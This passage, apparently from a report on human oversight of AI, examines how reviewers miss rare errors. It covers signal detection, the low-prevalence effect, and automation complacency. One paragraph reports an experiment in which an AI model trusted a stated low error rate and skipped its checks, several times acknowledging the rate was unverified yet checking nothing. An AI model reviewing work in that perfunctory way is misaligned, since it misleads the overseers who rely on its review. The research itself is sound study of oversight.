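Klein and Feltmate accept that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but they think Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the older evidence. They also discuss another explanation, that observers stop attending for a while. A daydreaming observer reports nothing, so hits and false alarms both fall, which can look like a stricter criterion. One experiment that varied signal strength found evidence of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and lapses of attention. According to Hemmerich and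 colleagues, later studies using the same method confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses.

The change in criterion is therefore well established, but the loss of sensitivity is still disputed. A change in criterion can also cause more misses than a loss of sensitivity. A 1977 review by Swets, one of the theory's developers, found that when sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. For an observer who starts with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a criterion (c) of 0, a 20% loss of sensitivity raises misses from 16% to 21%, while raising the criterion to 1 instead increases them to 50%.

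### The low-prevalence effect

People also miss rare targets that stay in view. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search images that somewhat resembled X-rays of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. They could look at each image for as long as they liked, so the result doesn't depend on catching a brief signal.

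Wolfe and Van Wert later explained the effect with two thresholds. When targets are rare, observers demand more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up the search sooner. Fleck and Mitroff suggested in 2007 that in many misses, people saw the target but pressed "no" out of habit after giving that answer hundreds of times in a row. In their experiment, misses of rare targets became uncommon once people could correct their last answer. Later experiments found that the effect often survives such corrections, so habit can't be the whole explanation.

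The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing an inserted case. Months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single session, so half of the cases they saw had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the session.

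The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that their decisions would not affect patients. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which would reduce the difference in misses. But false alarms fell only from 27% in the session to 20% in the clinic, which was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, the rates imply that d′ was about 1.8 in the session and 1.4 in the clinic, so something besides a stricter criterion, such as time pressure, may have contributed to the additional misses in the clinic. The calculation is rough because it pools several radiologists and rests on 50 cancers. The test cases also included cancers that earlier readers had missed, so the 30% miss rate does not estimate how many cancers screening normally misses.

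The effect also appears when targets come in many forms. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed people dashboard camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a braking car, a pedestrian or an animal. People missed 18.2% of hazards when half of the clips contained one and 39.7% when 4% did. Their false alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%, and their ability to tell clips with hazards from clips without them did not change significantly. In another experiment, people missed 56.9% of hazards when 1% of clips contained one, though each person saw only five hazards at that rate. Warning people about the effect and telling them to look out for rare hazards made no significant difference.

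Laboratory experiments seldom use targets that appear in much less than 1% of trials, because people would have to complete thousands of trials to see a few of them. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2013) avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search X-rays of luggage for forbidden items. The data covered about 200 million trials, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, an article by the Association for Psychological Science. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of trials, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. Detection rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of an item's frequency.

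People playing on their phones have little reason to be careful, and some rare items may have been harder to recognise. The result still raises a concern about tasks with many kinds of target, because an observer can see targets fairly often but almost never see the kind that matters in the next case. Mitroff pointed out that about 1% of mammograms may show cancer, while a particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer.

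### How consistent is the effect?

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 40–60% and one of 1–30%. At low prevalence, observers' criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), a very large effect. Sensitivity did not change reliably (g = 0.13, with an interval that included zero). The paper also found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

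The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments more likely explain this, and doubt that unpublished results would overturn the finding. They estimate that a new study could find a shift anywhere from 0.10 to 3.50. They could not obtain usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified, and most of the low-prevalence conditions they did include had targets in 2–5% of cases. Few had targets in less than 1% of cases, the range in which a very reliable AI would make errors.

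The shift was larger, by 0.97 standard deviations, when observers learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that people were right to report nothing, so they learn that targets are rare. Kosovicheva and colleagues found no significant effect of prevalence when they removed this feedback from the road-hazard task. Laboratory studies may therefore overstate the problem for jobs in which people seldom learn whether they were right.

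Without feedback, people sometimes make the opposite mistake. Levari and colleagues showed in 2018 that when blue dots became rare, people began to call ambiguous purplish dots blue. If reviewers of AI output did the same, they would mistake more harmless quirks for errors as real errors became rarer, and would wrongly override the AI more often. However, search experiments have seldom found this effect, and the radiologists in the Evans study, who already knew from training and experience that cancer is rare, missed more cancers in the clinic even though immediate feedback is uncommon there.

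### When a strict criterion does harm

Missing more targets when they are rare can be reasonable. It is sensible to assume that an ambiguous shape in the sky is an aeroplane and not a flying saucer. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate how much evidence an observer should require before reporting a target, provided that someone specifies how bad each kind of error would be. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) note in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that research on uncertain payoffs and research on uncertain perceptions have largely developed separately, although a decision such as whether to order a biopsy involves both.

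Let p be the prevalence of targets, which is the failure rate if the targets are AI errors. The observer should report a target when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a case with a target as from a case without one, where

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The first factor is the odds against a target. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the corresponding criterion, which is

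c = ln β / d′

Suppose 1% of cases contain a target and the observer has a d′ of 2. If misses and false alarms are equally harmful, β is 99 and the best criterion is ln 99 / 2, or about 2.3. The formula for hits then gives a miss rate of Φ(2.3 − 1), or about 90%. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, β is 1 and the best criterion is 0. The observer then misses 16% of targets and raises false alarms in 16% of cases without a target. The table compares the two criteria over 10,000 cases, counting a false alarm as one unit of harm and a miss as 99.

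| Policy | Misses, out of 100 targets | False alarms | Accuracy | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never report a target | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 9,900 |
| Maximise accuracy | 90.3 | 4.8 | 99.05% | 8,940 |
| Minimise expected harm | 15.9 | 1,571 | 84.1% | 3,140 |

An employer who judged observers by accuracy would prefer one who maximises accuracy to one who minimises harm, even though the first is barely more useful than someone who never looks. The second makes almost 17 times as many errors, including about 19 false alarms for every target found, but does about a third as much harm.

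The same calculation suggests that people in the road-hazard experiment did not overreact to rarity. At a prevalence of 4%, and given their sensitivity, the most accurate criterion would have missed about half of the hazards, and they missed 40%. Their criterion was roughly the best one if a missed hazard is twice as bad as a false alarm. On a real road, a miss is presumably much worse than that relative to a false alarm. If it were 24 times as bad, the best criterion would be zero, and they would have missed only about 10% of hazards. But after each clip, participants saw only whether they were correct, so the feedback gave misses and false alarms equal weight.

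At the usual prevalence of 0.3%, the formula and the mammography study's pooled rates imply that the radiologists' criterion for recall in the clinic was about right if a missed cancer is 270 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman for more tests. They recalled too few women if a missed cancer is worse than that, and too many if it is less bad. The rise in misses from 12% to 30% cannot show which is true, because the best criterion also becomes stricter as prevalence falls.

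Sometimes a reviewer should require even stronger evidence before rejecting an output. In the earlier checking example, the reviewer caught half of the errors and wrongly rejected 1% of correct outputs, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.3. With that sensitivity and the same failure rate and costs, the reviewer would do best to catch only 30% of errors and wrongly reject 0.2% of correct outputs. Before subtracting the cost of the check, this would save about 1.9 per case, while the original criterion saved almost nothing. Each check cost 2, so checking would still not quite be worthwhile. It would become worthwhile only if the reviewer got better at telling errors from correct outputs or if checks cost less.

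### Do people respond to severity or frequency?

An observer who wants to minimise expected harm should respond to the stakes as strongly as to prevalence, because halving the harm from missing a rare target has almost the same effect on the best decision threshold, β, as halving the target's prevalence. People do not seem to treat the two alike. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, gave some targets a higher reward and made others more common. When the two conflicted, prevalence had the stronger effect on how people searched. Rewards still mattered, because people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards were unequal than when they were equal.

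Kosovicheva and colleagues cite older experiments in which payoffs also shifted the criterion less than prevalence did. The mammography study suggests that even very high stakes don't remove the prevalence effect, since the radiologists believed they were treating real patients. But the study couldn't vary the stakes, so it can't show how much worse the radiologists would have done if less had been at stake.

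Basing reliance on expected harm is difficult in practice because people learn from experience how often something goes wrong and adjust to that frequency. They have few chances to learn how bad a rare disaster is, so their habits may come closer to maximising accuracy than to minimising harm, even if they would reject accuracy as a goal when asked.

### From tumours and weapons to AI errors

Baggage screeners know roughly what a gun looks like in an X-ray, but AI errors, such as a wrong dose, an invented court case or a missing warning, have no typical appearance. *How did I miss that?* (Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill, 2017) describes the nearest laboratory equivalent, a task developed to study how radiologists miss problems they were not looking for, such as a broken rib on a scan for pneumonia. Volunteers searched for three specific objects, such as a particular rabbit, and for anything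 in three broad categories, such as furniture. They missed the category targets much more often. The gap was widest when category targets were rare, when volunteers missed them about seven times as often as the specific objects.

Together with the results for road hazards, this suggests that the low-prevalence effect extends to varied targets and that people find loosely defined targets harder at any prevalence. Even "furniture" is much better defined than "anything wrong with this document". The baggage game also suggests that varied errors are hard to notice. If an AI errs in 1% of cases and its errors fall equally into 20 kinds, each kind appears in one case in 2,000, which is within the range where players missed most items. The comparison is imperfect because reviewers don't always have to recognise each kind of error. For example, a lawyer who looks up every citation in a brief will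 find the invented ones without knowing what they tend to look like.

Looking things up matters because many AI errors can't be detected from the text alone. An invented citation can look exactly like a real one, however carefully it is read. A reviewer who only reads the output may therefore have a d′ close to zero for such errors. With a d′ of 0.5, a prevalence of 1% and misses 99 times as bad as false alarms, even a reviewer using the best possible criterion would miss 40% of errors and reject 40% of correct outputs. Evidence from another source can raise d′, which changing the criterion can't do.

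The vigilance decrement probably applies to a narrower range of AI work. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections don't decline over a watch when the signal stays in view. An error in a written report stays in view, unlike the double jump of a clock hand in Mackworth's task. That task is closer to supervising an AI agent or a self-driving car in real time, where a person has to notice a brief sign of trouble after an hour in which nothing has gone wrong. A tired reader may also miss errors in a report, but Mackworth's curve doesn't predict how many.

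Feedback is the hardest condition to compare. Reviewers of AI output rarely find out whether every decision was right, so the meta-analysis suggests a weaker shift than in most experiments. But the feedback they do get may be lopsided. A reviewer who rejects a correct answer often discovers the mistake when the redone work gives the same result, while an error that slips through may go unnoticed for years. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers similarly notice each time they brake for nothing and may become slower to react to real hazards. If reviewers respond the same way, they will learn to reject less often, even when the AI's errors are severe enough to justify many false alarms.

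Most of these experiments also asked people to search without help. Someone reviewing an AI's work starts with a finished answer and often remembers that the previous several hundred were right, which may affect how closely they look.

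## Do people check a reliable AI less than they should?

People who work with a reliable system usually check it less over time, and often they are right to. If an AI errs a tenth as often as it used to, reviewers doing the same checks find a tenth as many errors, and they may have better uses for their time. Checking less counts as automation complacency only if people check less than would be best. Many experiments show that people miss the failures of automated systems, but far fewer show that those people would have been better off checking more.

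### The complacency experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments in which 40 people used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer. An earlier report from the same project, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), details the method and results for 24 participants. The participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while software monitored four gauges for faults. The software corrected most of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block, and participants had to notice and correct the rest.

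For one group, the software's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of these participants and 9 for the other half. For a second group, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The groups did about equally well in the first block, but in every later block the second group caught significantly more of the faults that the software missed. The second group's detection rate for these faults passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off without warning. The constant-reliability group then improved but still detected fewer faults than the second group.

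Within that group, people whose software missed two faults per block did no worse than people whose software missed seven, although the low-prevalence effect predicts that people miss more failures when failures are rarer. Parasuraman and colleagues thought people form an early opinion of a system that behaves consistently and then stop revising that opinion. However, the subgroups were so small that the study could have missed a real difference, and neither version of the software was nearly as reliable as a good modern AI.

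Participants who only had to watch the gauges caught the software's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, likewise concludes that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. The findings therefore apply more directly to someone supervising several AI agents while answering email than to someone whose only task is reviewing one document.

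Failures in these experiments were also frequent, with at least two every ten minutes. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. People who also had to do a tracking task and manage fuel were worse at noticing this failure than at noticing engine faults without automation. More of them caught it if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only watched the engine display did equally well early and late. A third group, doing a much simpler watching task, also got worse with time, so part of the decline may be the ordinary vigilance decrement and have little to do with trust in the automation.

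### When is a missed failure a sign of complacency?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this research in 2000. Anyone with several things to watch has to look away from each of them some of the time, so even a person who divides their attention optimally will miss some failures. A miss is evidence of complacency only if the person looked less often than was optimal. Moray and Inagaki also disliked the word "complacency" because it blames the operator for something that "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, quotes this passage on its page *Complacency*.

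The flight simulator shows why the objection matters. A fault that the software missed stayed on the display for ten seconds and then corrected itself. A participant who glanced at the gauges at regular intervals and recognised any fault at once would catch 80% of these faults by glancing every 12.5 seconds, and a third by glancing every 30 seconds. If the software misses two faults per block, the participant would catch an average of 1.6 with 48 glances, or about 0.7 with 20. Whether 28 more glances are worth one more fault depends on the consequences of missing a fault, and in the simulator there were almost none. The researchers had also told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks while still watching for faults that the software missed.

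The same data partly address the objection. The variable-reliability group faced the same number of faults on average and caught more of them, yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they tracked the target. If the variable-reliability group's extra glances did not measurably worsen its tracking, the constant-reliability group could probably have looked more often too without tracking worse. This is better evidence of complacency than the missed faults alone, although with 24 participants a modest effect on tracking could have gone undetected.

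*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* defines the best pattern of glances for this kind of simulator, assigns a penalty to departures from it, and applies the result to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than people with other kinds, but they became more efficient as the sessions went on. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient, so they may have monitored poorly because they were still learning how to divide their attention.

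### How long should a check last?

Checking a finished report is simpler than scanning gauges because the errors stay on the page, so the reader only has to decide when to stop looking for them. *Counting the Bandages* derives an answer from search theory, which the US Navy developed during the Second World War to hunt submarines.

Suppose that each minute of checking costs c and that a reviewer who keeps looking finds an error at a steady rate λ. An error then survives a check of t minutes with probability e^(−λt). If the AI's failure rate is p and an uncorrected error costs L, the expected cost per case is

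c·t + p·L·e^(−λt)

The first term rises as the check gets longer and the second falls. The total is lowest when one more moment of checking would save exactly as much as it costs, which is when

λ·p·L·e^(−λt) = c

Dividing both sides by λL gives

p·e^(−λt) = c / (λL)

The left side is the share of all cases in which an error escapes. The right side contains the cost of a minute, the ease of finding errors and the severity of an error, but not the AI's failure rate. Solving for t gives the length of the best check:

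t = (1/λ) · ln(λ·p·L / c)

If p is already below c/(λL), even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the reviewer should not check at all.

Suppose an uncorrected error does as much harm as losing 10,000 minutes (c = 1, L = 10,000), and finding an error takes two minutes on average (λ = 0.5). Then c/(λL) is 0.02%.

| AI's failure rate | Best check, in minutes | Share of errors caught | Errors that escape, per 10,000 cases |
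|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.4 | 99.8% | 2 |
| 1% | 7.8 | 98% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 3.2 | 80% | 2 |
| 0.02% | 0 | 0% | 2 |
| 0.01% | 0 | 0% | 1 |

Two errors per 10,000 cases get past the reviewer whether the AI errs in a tenth of its cases or a thousandth. A more reliable AI saves the reviewer time, but it doesn't reduce the errors in the finished work until it is so reliable that the reviewer stops checking. As the AI improves, the share of its errors that the reviewer catches falls from almost all to none. An investigator who measured only that share would conclude that the reviewer was growing complacent, even though the reviewer was checking the right amount at every stage.

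The formula depends on the failure rate and the severity only through their product, p·L, which is the expected harm. If a new version of an AI errs a tenth as often but its errors are ten times as severe, the best check is as long as before. A reviewer who noticed only the improvement in reliability would cut the check by 4.6 minutes and let through ten times as many errors as they should. People therefore risk checking a reliable AI too little when its errors are severe, if they respond to how often it fails and neglect how severe the failures are.

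It is a generous assumption that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error. The model also leaves out false overrides, which can make a longer check worse than a shorter one. With other assumptions about how detection improves over time, the escape rate is no longer constant. If errors take 20 minutes to find on average, c/(λL) rises to 0.2%. An AI that errs once in 1,000 cases falls below that threshold, so in the model a reviewer shouldn't read its output, although its errors are as severe as before. The remedy is to make errors easier to find, which Moray and Inagaki argued is a matter of design.

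### The cost of misjudging the failure rate

A reviewer has to know p to apply the formula. *Counting the Bandages* also calculates the loss from being wrong about it. If reviewers believe that the AI's failure rate is p/m, and would still check a little at that rate, the expected cost per case rises by

(c/λ) · (m − 1 − ln m)

With the figures above and a true error rate of 1%, a reviewer who assumes the AI errs in 0.1% of cases saves 4.6 minutes of checking but loses 13.4 minutes overall, while one who assumes 10% loses only 2.8 minutes overall. A reviewer who is unsure of the failure rate should therefore lean towards the longer check, unless false overrides have serious consequences.

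The paper's experiment with Claude Sonnet 5.5, described earlier, also shows how a false belief about the error rate can cause all of the harm by itself. In this part, 30% of the briefs that the model checked contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate, no brief went out with a wrong figure. When they gave the rate as 3%, the model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the values in the instructions, the model saved 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of harm. A full check would not have been worthwhile at an error rate of 3%, so the model's main mistake was to believe the number. Adding a warning to treat the stated record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the stated rate as unverified and then checked nothing. This was a single AI model that was given explicit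 values for time and harm, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but is not evidence about people.

The paper also re-analyses a study of people, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. The AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 24.5 wrong answers per 100 tasks, so it was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right. A client making a large decision would surely lose more than that from a wrong answer, but this was an experiment, and wrong answers harmed no client. The consultants may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have judged correctly that little was at stake. The data fit both explanations.

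Even reviewers who know the failure rate may check too little if, as in the earlier hospital example, they bear only a tenth of the loss from an error. For an AI that errs in 0.1% of cases, the checking time that is best for them falls from 3.2 minutes to zero. In a model by Mackowiak and a colleague, people can process only a limited amount of information, and they end up unprepared for a rare event if the right response to it is unrelated to what they normally do. Similarly, approving correct outputs does little to prepare a reviewer to reject a wrong one. Under some conditions in the model, society would be better off if everyone thought harder about rare events than they would choose to.

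### What experience teaches about rare failures

Most people who use an AI never see a measured failure rate. They judge how often it fails from their own experience, which is a poor guide when failures are rare.

In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues offered the same gambles to two groups of people. One group read the odds, and the other had to discover them by pressing buttons that showed sample outcomes, for as long as they liked. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was taken by 36% of those who read the odds and 72% of those who sampled. The samplers typically drew about 15 outcomes across both options, and someone who draws seven from the risky option has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss.

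Craig Fox and Liat Hadar replied in 2006 that many of these people had encountered the rare loss less often than its true rate, or not at all, and had not undervalued it. Their choices made sense given what they had seen. A 2018 meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices by Dirk Wulff and colleagues largely supported this view, finding that small samples were the main cause of the difference. But some of the difference remained even when people had seen the rare outcome at about its true rate.

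With a reliable AI, small samples are a severe problem even without any further bias. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people each use an AI for 500 cases, and it errs once in 1,000 cases.

| Failures that a person has met | Number of people | Failure rate they have experienced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 0% |
| One | 303 | 0.2% |
| Two or more | 90 | 0.4% or higher |

Nobody has seen the AI fail at its true rate of 0.1%. Most people have seen no failures, and if they conclude that the AI doesn't fail and stop checking, their expected cost per case is 10 with the earlier figures, compared with 5.2 for the best check. The others have seen it fail at least twice as often as the true rate. The table applies only if people notice every failure. If half of the failures go unnoticed, about 780 of the 1,000 people will believe they have never seen one.

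### Programmers who missed silent failures

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well programmers notice silent failures in an AI agent's work. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked more carefully when the stakes were high and less carefully after a run of successes. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

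In the main experiment, 36 people each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. Two were correct. Two contained a visible failure, in which the automatic tests failed and a comment explained why. The other two contained a silent failure, a mistake that the tests did not catch. In one task, the agent's code for totalling a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

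Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent failures that had a result. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had fixed a failure than when they had missed one, so their confidence would have been almost no help in deciding which code needed a second look.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required tests. But in 23 cases the additional check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own work, and in five it addressed a risk unrelated to the mistake. Rerunning an example that contains no refund can't reveal that refunds are missing. For such a check, λ in the formula is close to zero, so spending longer on it is a waste of time. In another five cases, participants produced output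 that showed the mistake but didn't recognise it. Those who fixed a failure spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, but the longer time includes fixing the code, so it doesn't prove that a longer check would have helped the rest.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent failures that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If this pattern is real, a visible failure makes people more careful, and a single success undoes the effect. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It fits what the interviewees had said, but the 1 of 11 comes from only six people. The tasks also differed in difficulty, with between 8% and 75% of participants fixing the failure, although the difference remained after adjusting for this. Overall, participants fixed silent failures at about the same rate after a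 visible one (40%) as before (39%).

Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had really performed. They fixed 28% of the silent failures before this and 51% afterwards, and the difference remained significant after adjusting for task difficulty. They checked no more often than before, but they more often recognised what their checks showed. Practice or suspicion could explain some of this improvement. One participant said that failing a task had made him think there might be a trap.

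The miss rate alone doesn't show whether these programmers checked less than they should have. A third of the tasks contained a silent failure, far above the rate needed to make checking worthwhile in most real work. But wrong code had no bad consequences in the study, and one participant said she put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. The clearer failing was that most participants thought the code was correct. People who know they have skipped a check can warn a colleague or return to it later.

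### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle fitted with the company's own automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed, so there is little doubt that this person should have been watching. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in 2019.

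The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement with each change, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the system detected the danger, it delayed braking for one second because Uber had programmed it to do so to prevent needless emergency stops. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about one second before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe.

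This case meets Moray and Inagaki's test for complacency. The operator had no competing task that mattered, so she would have given up almost nothing by glancing at the road again, and a failure could kill someone. No plausible values of c and L would justify looking away for five seconds at a time on a public road at night. A miss by an operator who had been scanning the road normally would have been much weaker evidence of complacency.

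The investigators' findings also supported Moray and Inagaki's other point. They named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and inadequate measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but managers seldom reviewed the footage. An operator who looked at her phone on a quiet night would have found that the car drove without trouble and her employer didn't complain. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

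### Giving up on a good system

People can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a system that is still better than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

Severity and timing affect how people judge an AI after an error. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to act as military security operators or social media moderators and showed them an AI's labels for 14 images. For most participants, the AI labelled one harmless image as dangerous. Average trust afterwards was 3.27 out of 5 across the groups that saw a mild mistake and their matching control group, which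 saw none, and 3.03 in the groups assigned to severe mistakes. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came on the last image.

On the expected-harm view, it was reasonable for severe mistakes to lower trust more, since the AI mislabelled one image in 14 whether or not the mistake was severe. The effect of timing is harder to defend, because a mistake on the last image is no stronger evidence about a stable system's reliability than the same mistake on the first. A late mistake could, however, be a sign that something has changed. Individual conditions differed significantly only in the military scenario. The study measured self-reported trust, which predicts reliance only weakly, and it included no missed threats, which may affect people differently.

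The failure-rate estimate from the section on rare failures shows when it is a mistake to stop using an AI after it fails. In the hospital example, an error costs 10,000 and doing the work by hand costs 20 per case, so the AI is worth using if it errs in less than 0.2% of cases. If the staff start with a prior worth one failure in 1,000 cases and then see 2,000 cases without a failure, they estimate a failure rate of 1 in 3,000. A failure in the next case would roughly double the estimate to 2 in 3,001, or 0.07%, still well below the threshold. Returning to manual work would then cost 20 per case to avoid an expected harm of about 7 per case.

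Two changes to the example would make giving up more reasonable. If the failure came on the fifth case, the estimate would be 2 in 1,005, almost exactly at the threshold, because the staff would have seen so few successes. If the failure instead cost 100,000, more than anyone had thought possible, and the staff now expected others like it, the threshold would fall to 0.02% and the hospital should stop using the AI. In that second case, the staff would have learned mainly about L and only a little about p. Abandoning a system after a single disaster is therefore sometimes an overreaction, but sometimes it corrects an estimate of severity that was far too low.

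The fatal crash in Tempe was good reason to doubt Uber's self-driving system, but it was weak evidence about other companies' cars, which used different software and had different rules for their operators. Uber's test cars had driven only a few million miles by then, while the death rate on American roads was slightly more than one per 100 million miles. If the cars had driven three million miles and been as safe as an average driver, the chance of any death would have been less than 4%. The public became more wary of self-driving cars in general. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in the spring of 2018.

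## What has happened when clinicians relied on AI that was sometimes wrong?

Evidence about reliance is more direct in medicine than in most fields. Researchers can deliberately give doctors and nurses wrong advice and see whether it changes their decisions. In screening programmes, they can count the cancers that clinicians find and miss. In the experiments, clinicians followed bad advice but also ignored a good deal of good advice.

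### Nurses with good and bad predictions

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods describe their study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each assessed ten historical intensive-care cases. Participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with AI notes highlighting relevant vital signs, or with both.

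Nurses performed well if they showed high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others. They did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well nurses told the two groups apart without AI, so a fall of 100% means they no longer told them apart at all. For example, if nurses without AI rated emergencies three points higher than other cases, the best predictions would widen this gap to between 4.6 and 5 points. The worst would shrink it to 0.1 points at most, or reverse it, so that nurses worried more about the patients who were safe.

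When working alone, nurses easily handled some cases that the AI did poorly on, but they consistently misjudged those cases when they saw its misleading predictions. Follow-up analyses suggested that they could not reliably tell whether a prediction was right, and the researchers don't attribute the result to a lack of effort. Adding the highlighted vital signs to the predictions made no significant difference.

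These figures can support either view of reliance. If we use the middle of each range, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%, and assume that every prediction is either very good or very bad, nurses would do better on average with the AI as long as it misled them in fewer than about 36% of cases. An AI that misled them in 1% of cases would be well below that limit, but it would still do more harm than good if a loss mattered more than 55 times as much as a gain of the same size. That could be true if most of the helped patients would have received attention anyway and a misled nurse leaves a patient to collapse. The experiment can't settle this because it measured nurses' concern, not how they treated patients. The researchers' method, Joint Activity Testing, also deliberately includes cases where the AI does badly, so the results don't show how common such cases are.

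### Physicians who kept to a wrong classification

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether clinicians who follow bad advice still learn from what happens to their patients. In the study, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but both groups responded to the drug in the same way. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

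| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Share of "high" patients whom physicians treated | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "low" patients whom physicians treated | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness for "high" patients, out of 100 | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness for "low" patients, out of 100 | 51.0 | 47.2 |
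| Correct answer for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the drug worked equally well for everyone, but the 30 "low" patients received it less often than the 30 "high" patients, and about five fewer of them recovered as a result. In the second, the drug did nothing, but the physicians thought it worked and gave it mostly to the patients the AI had recommended it for.

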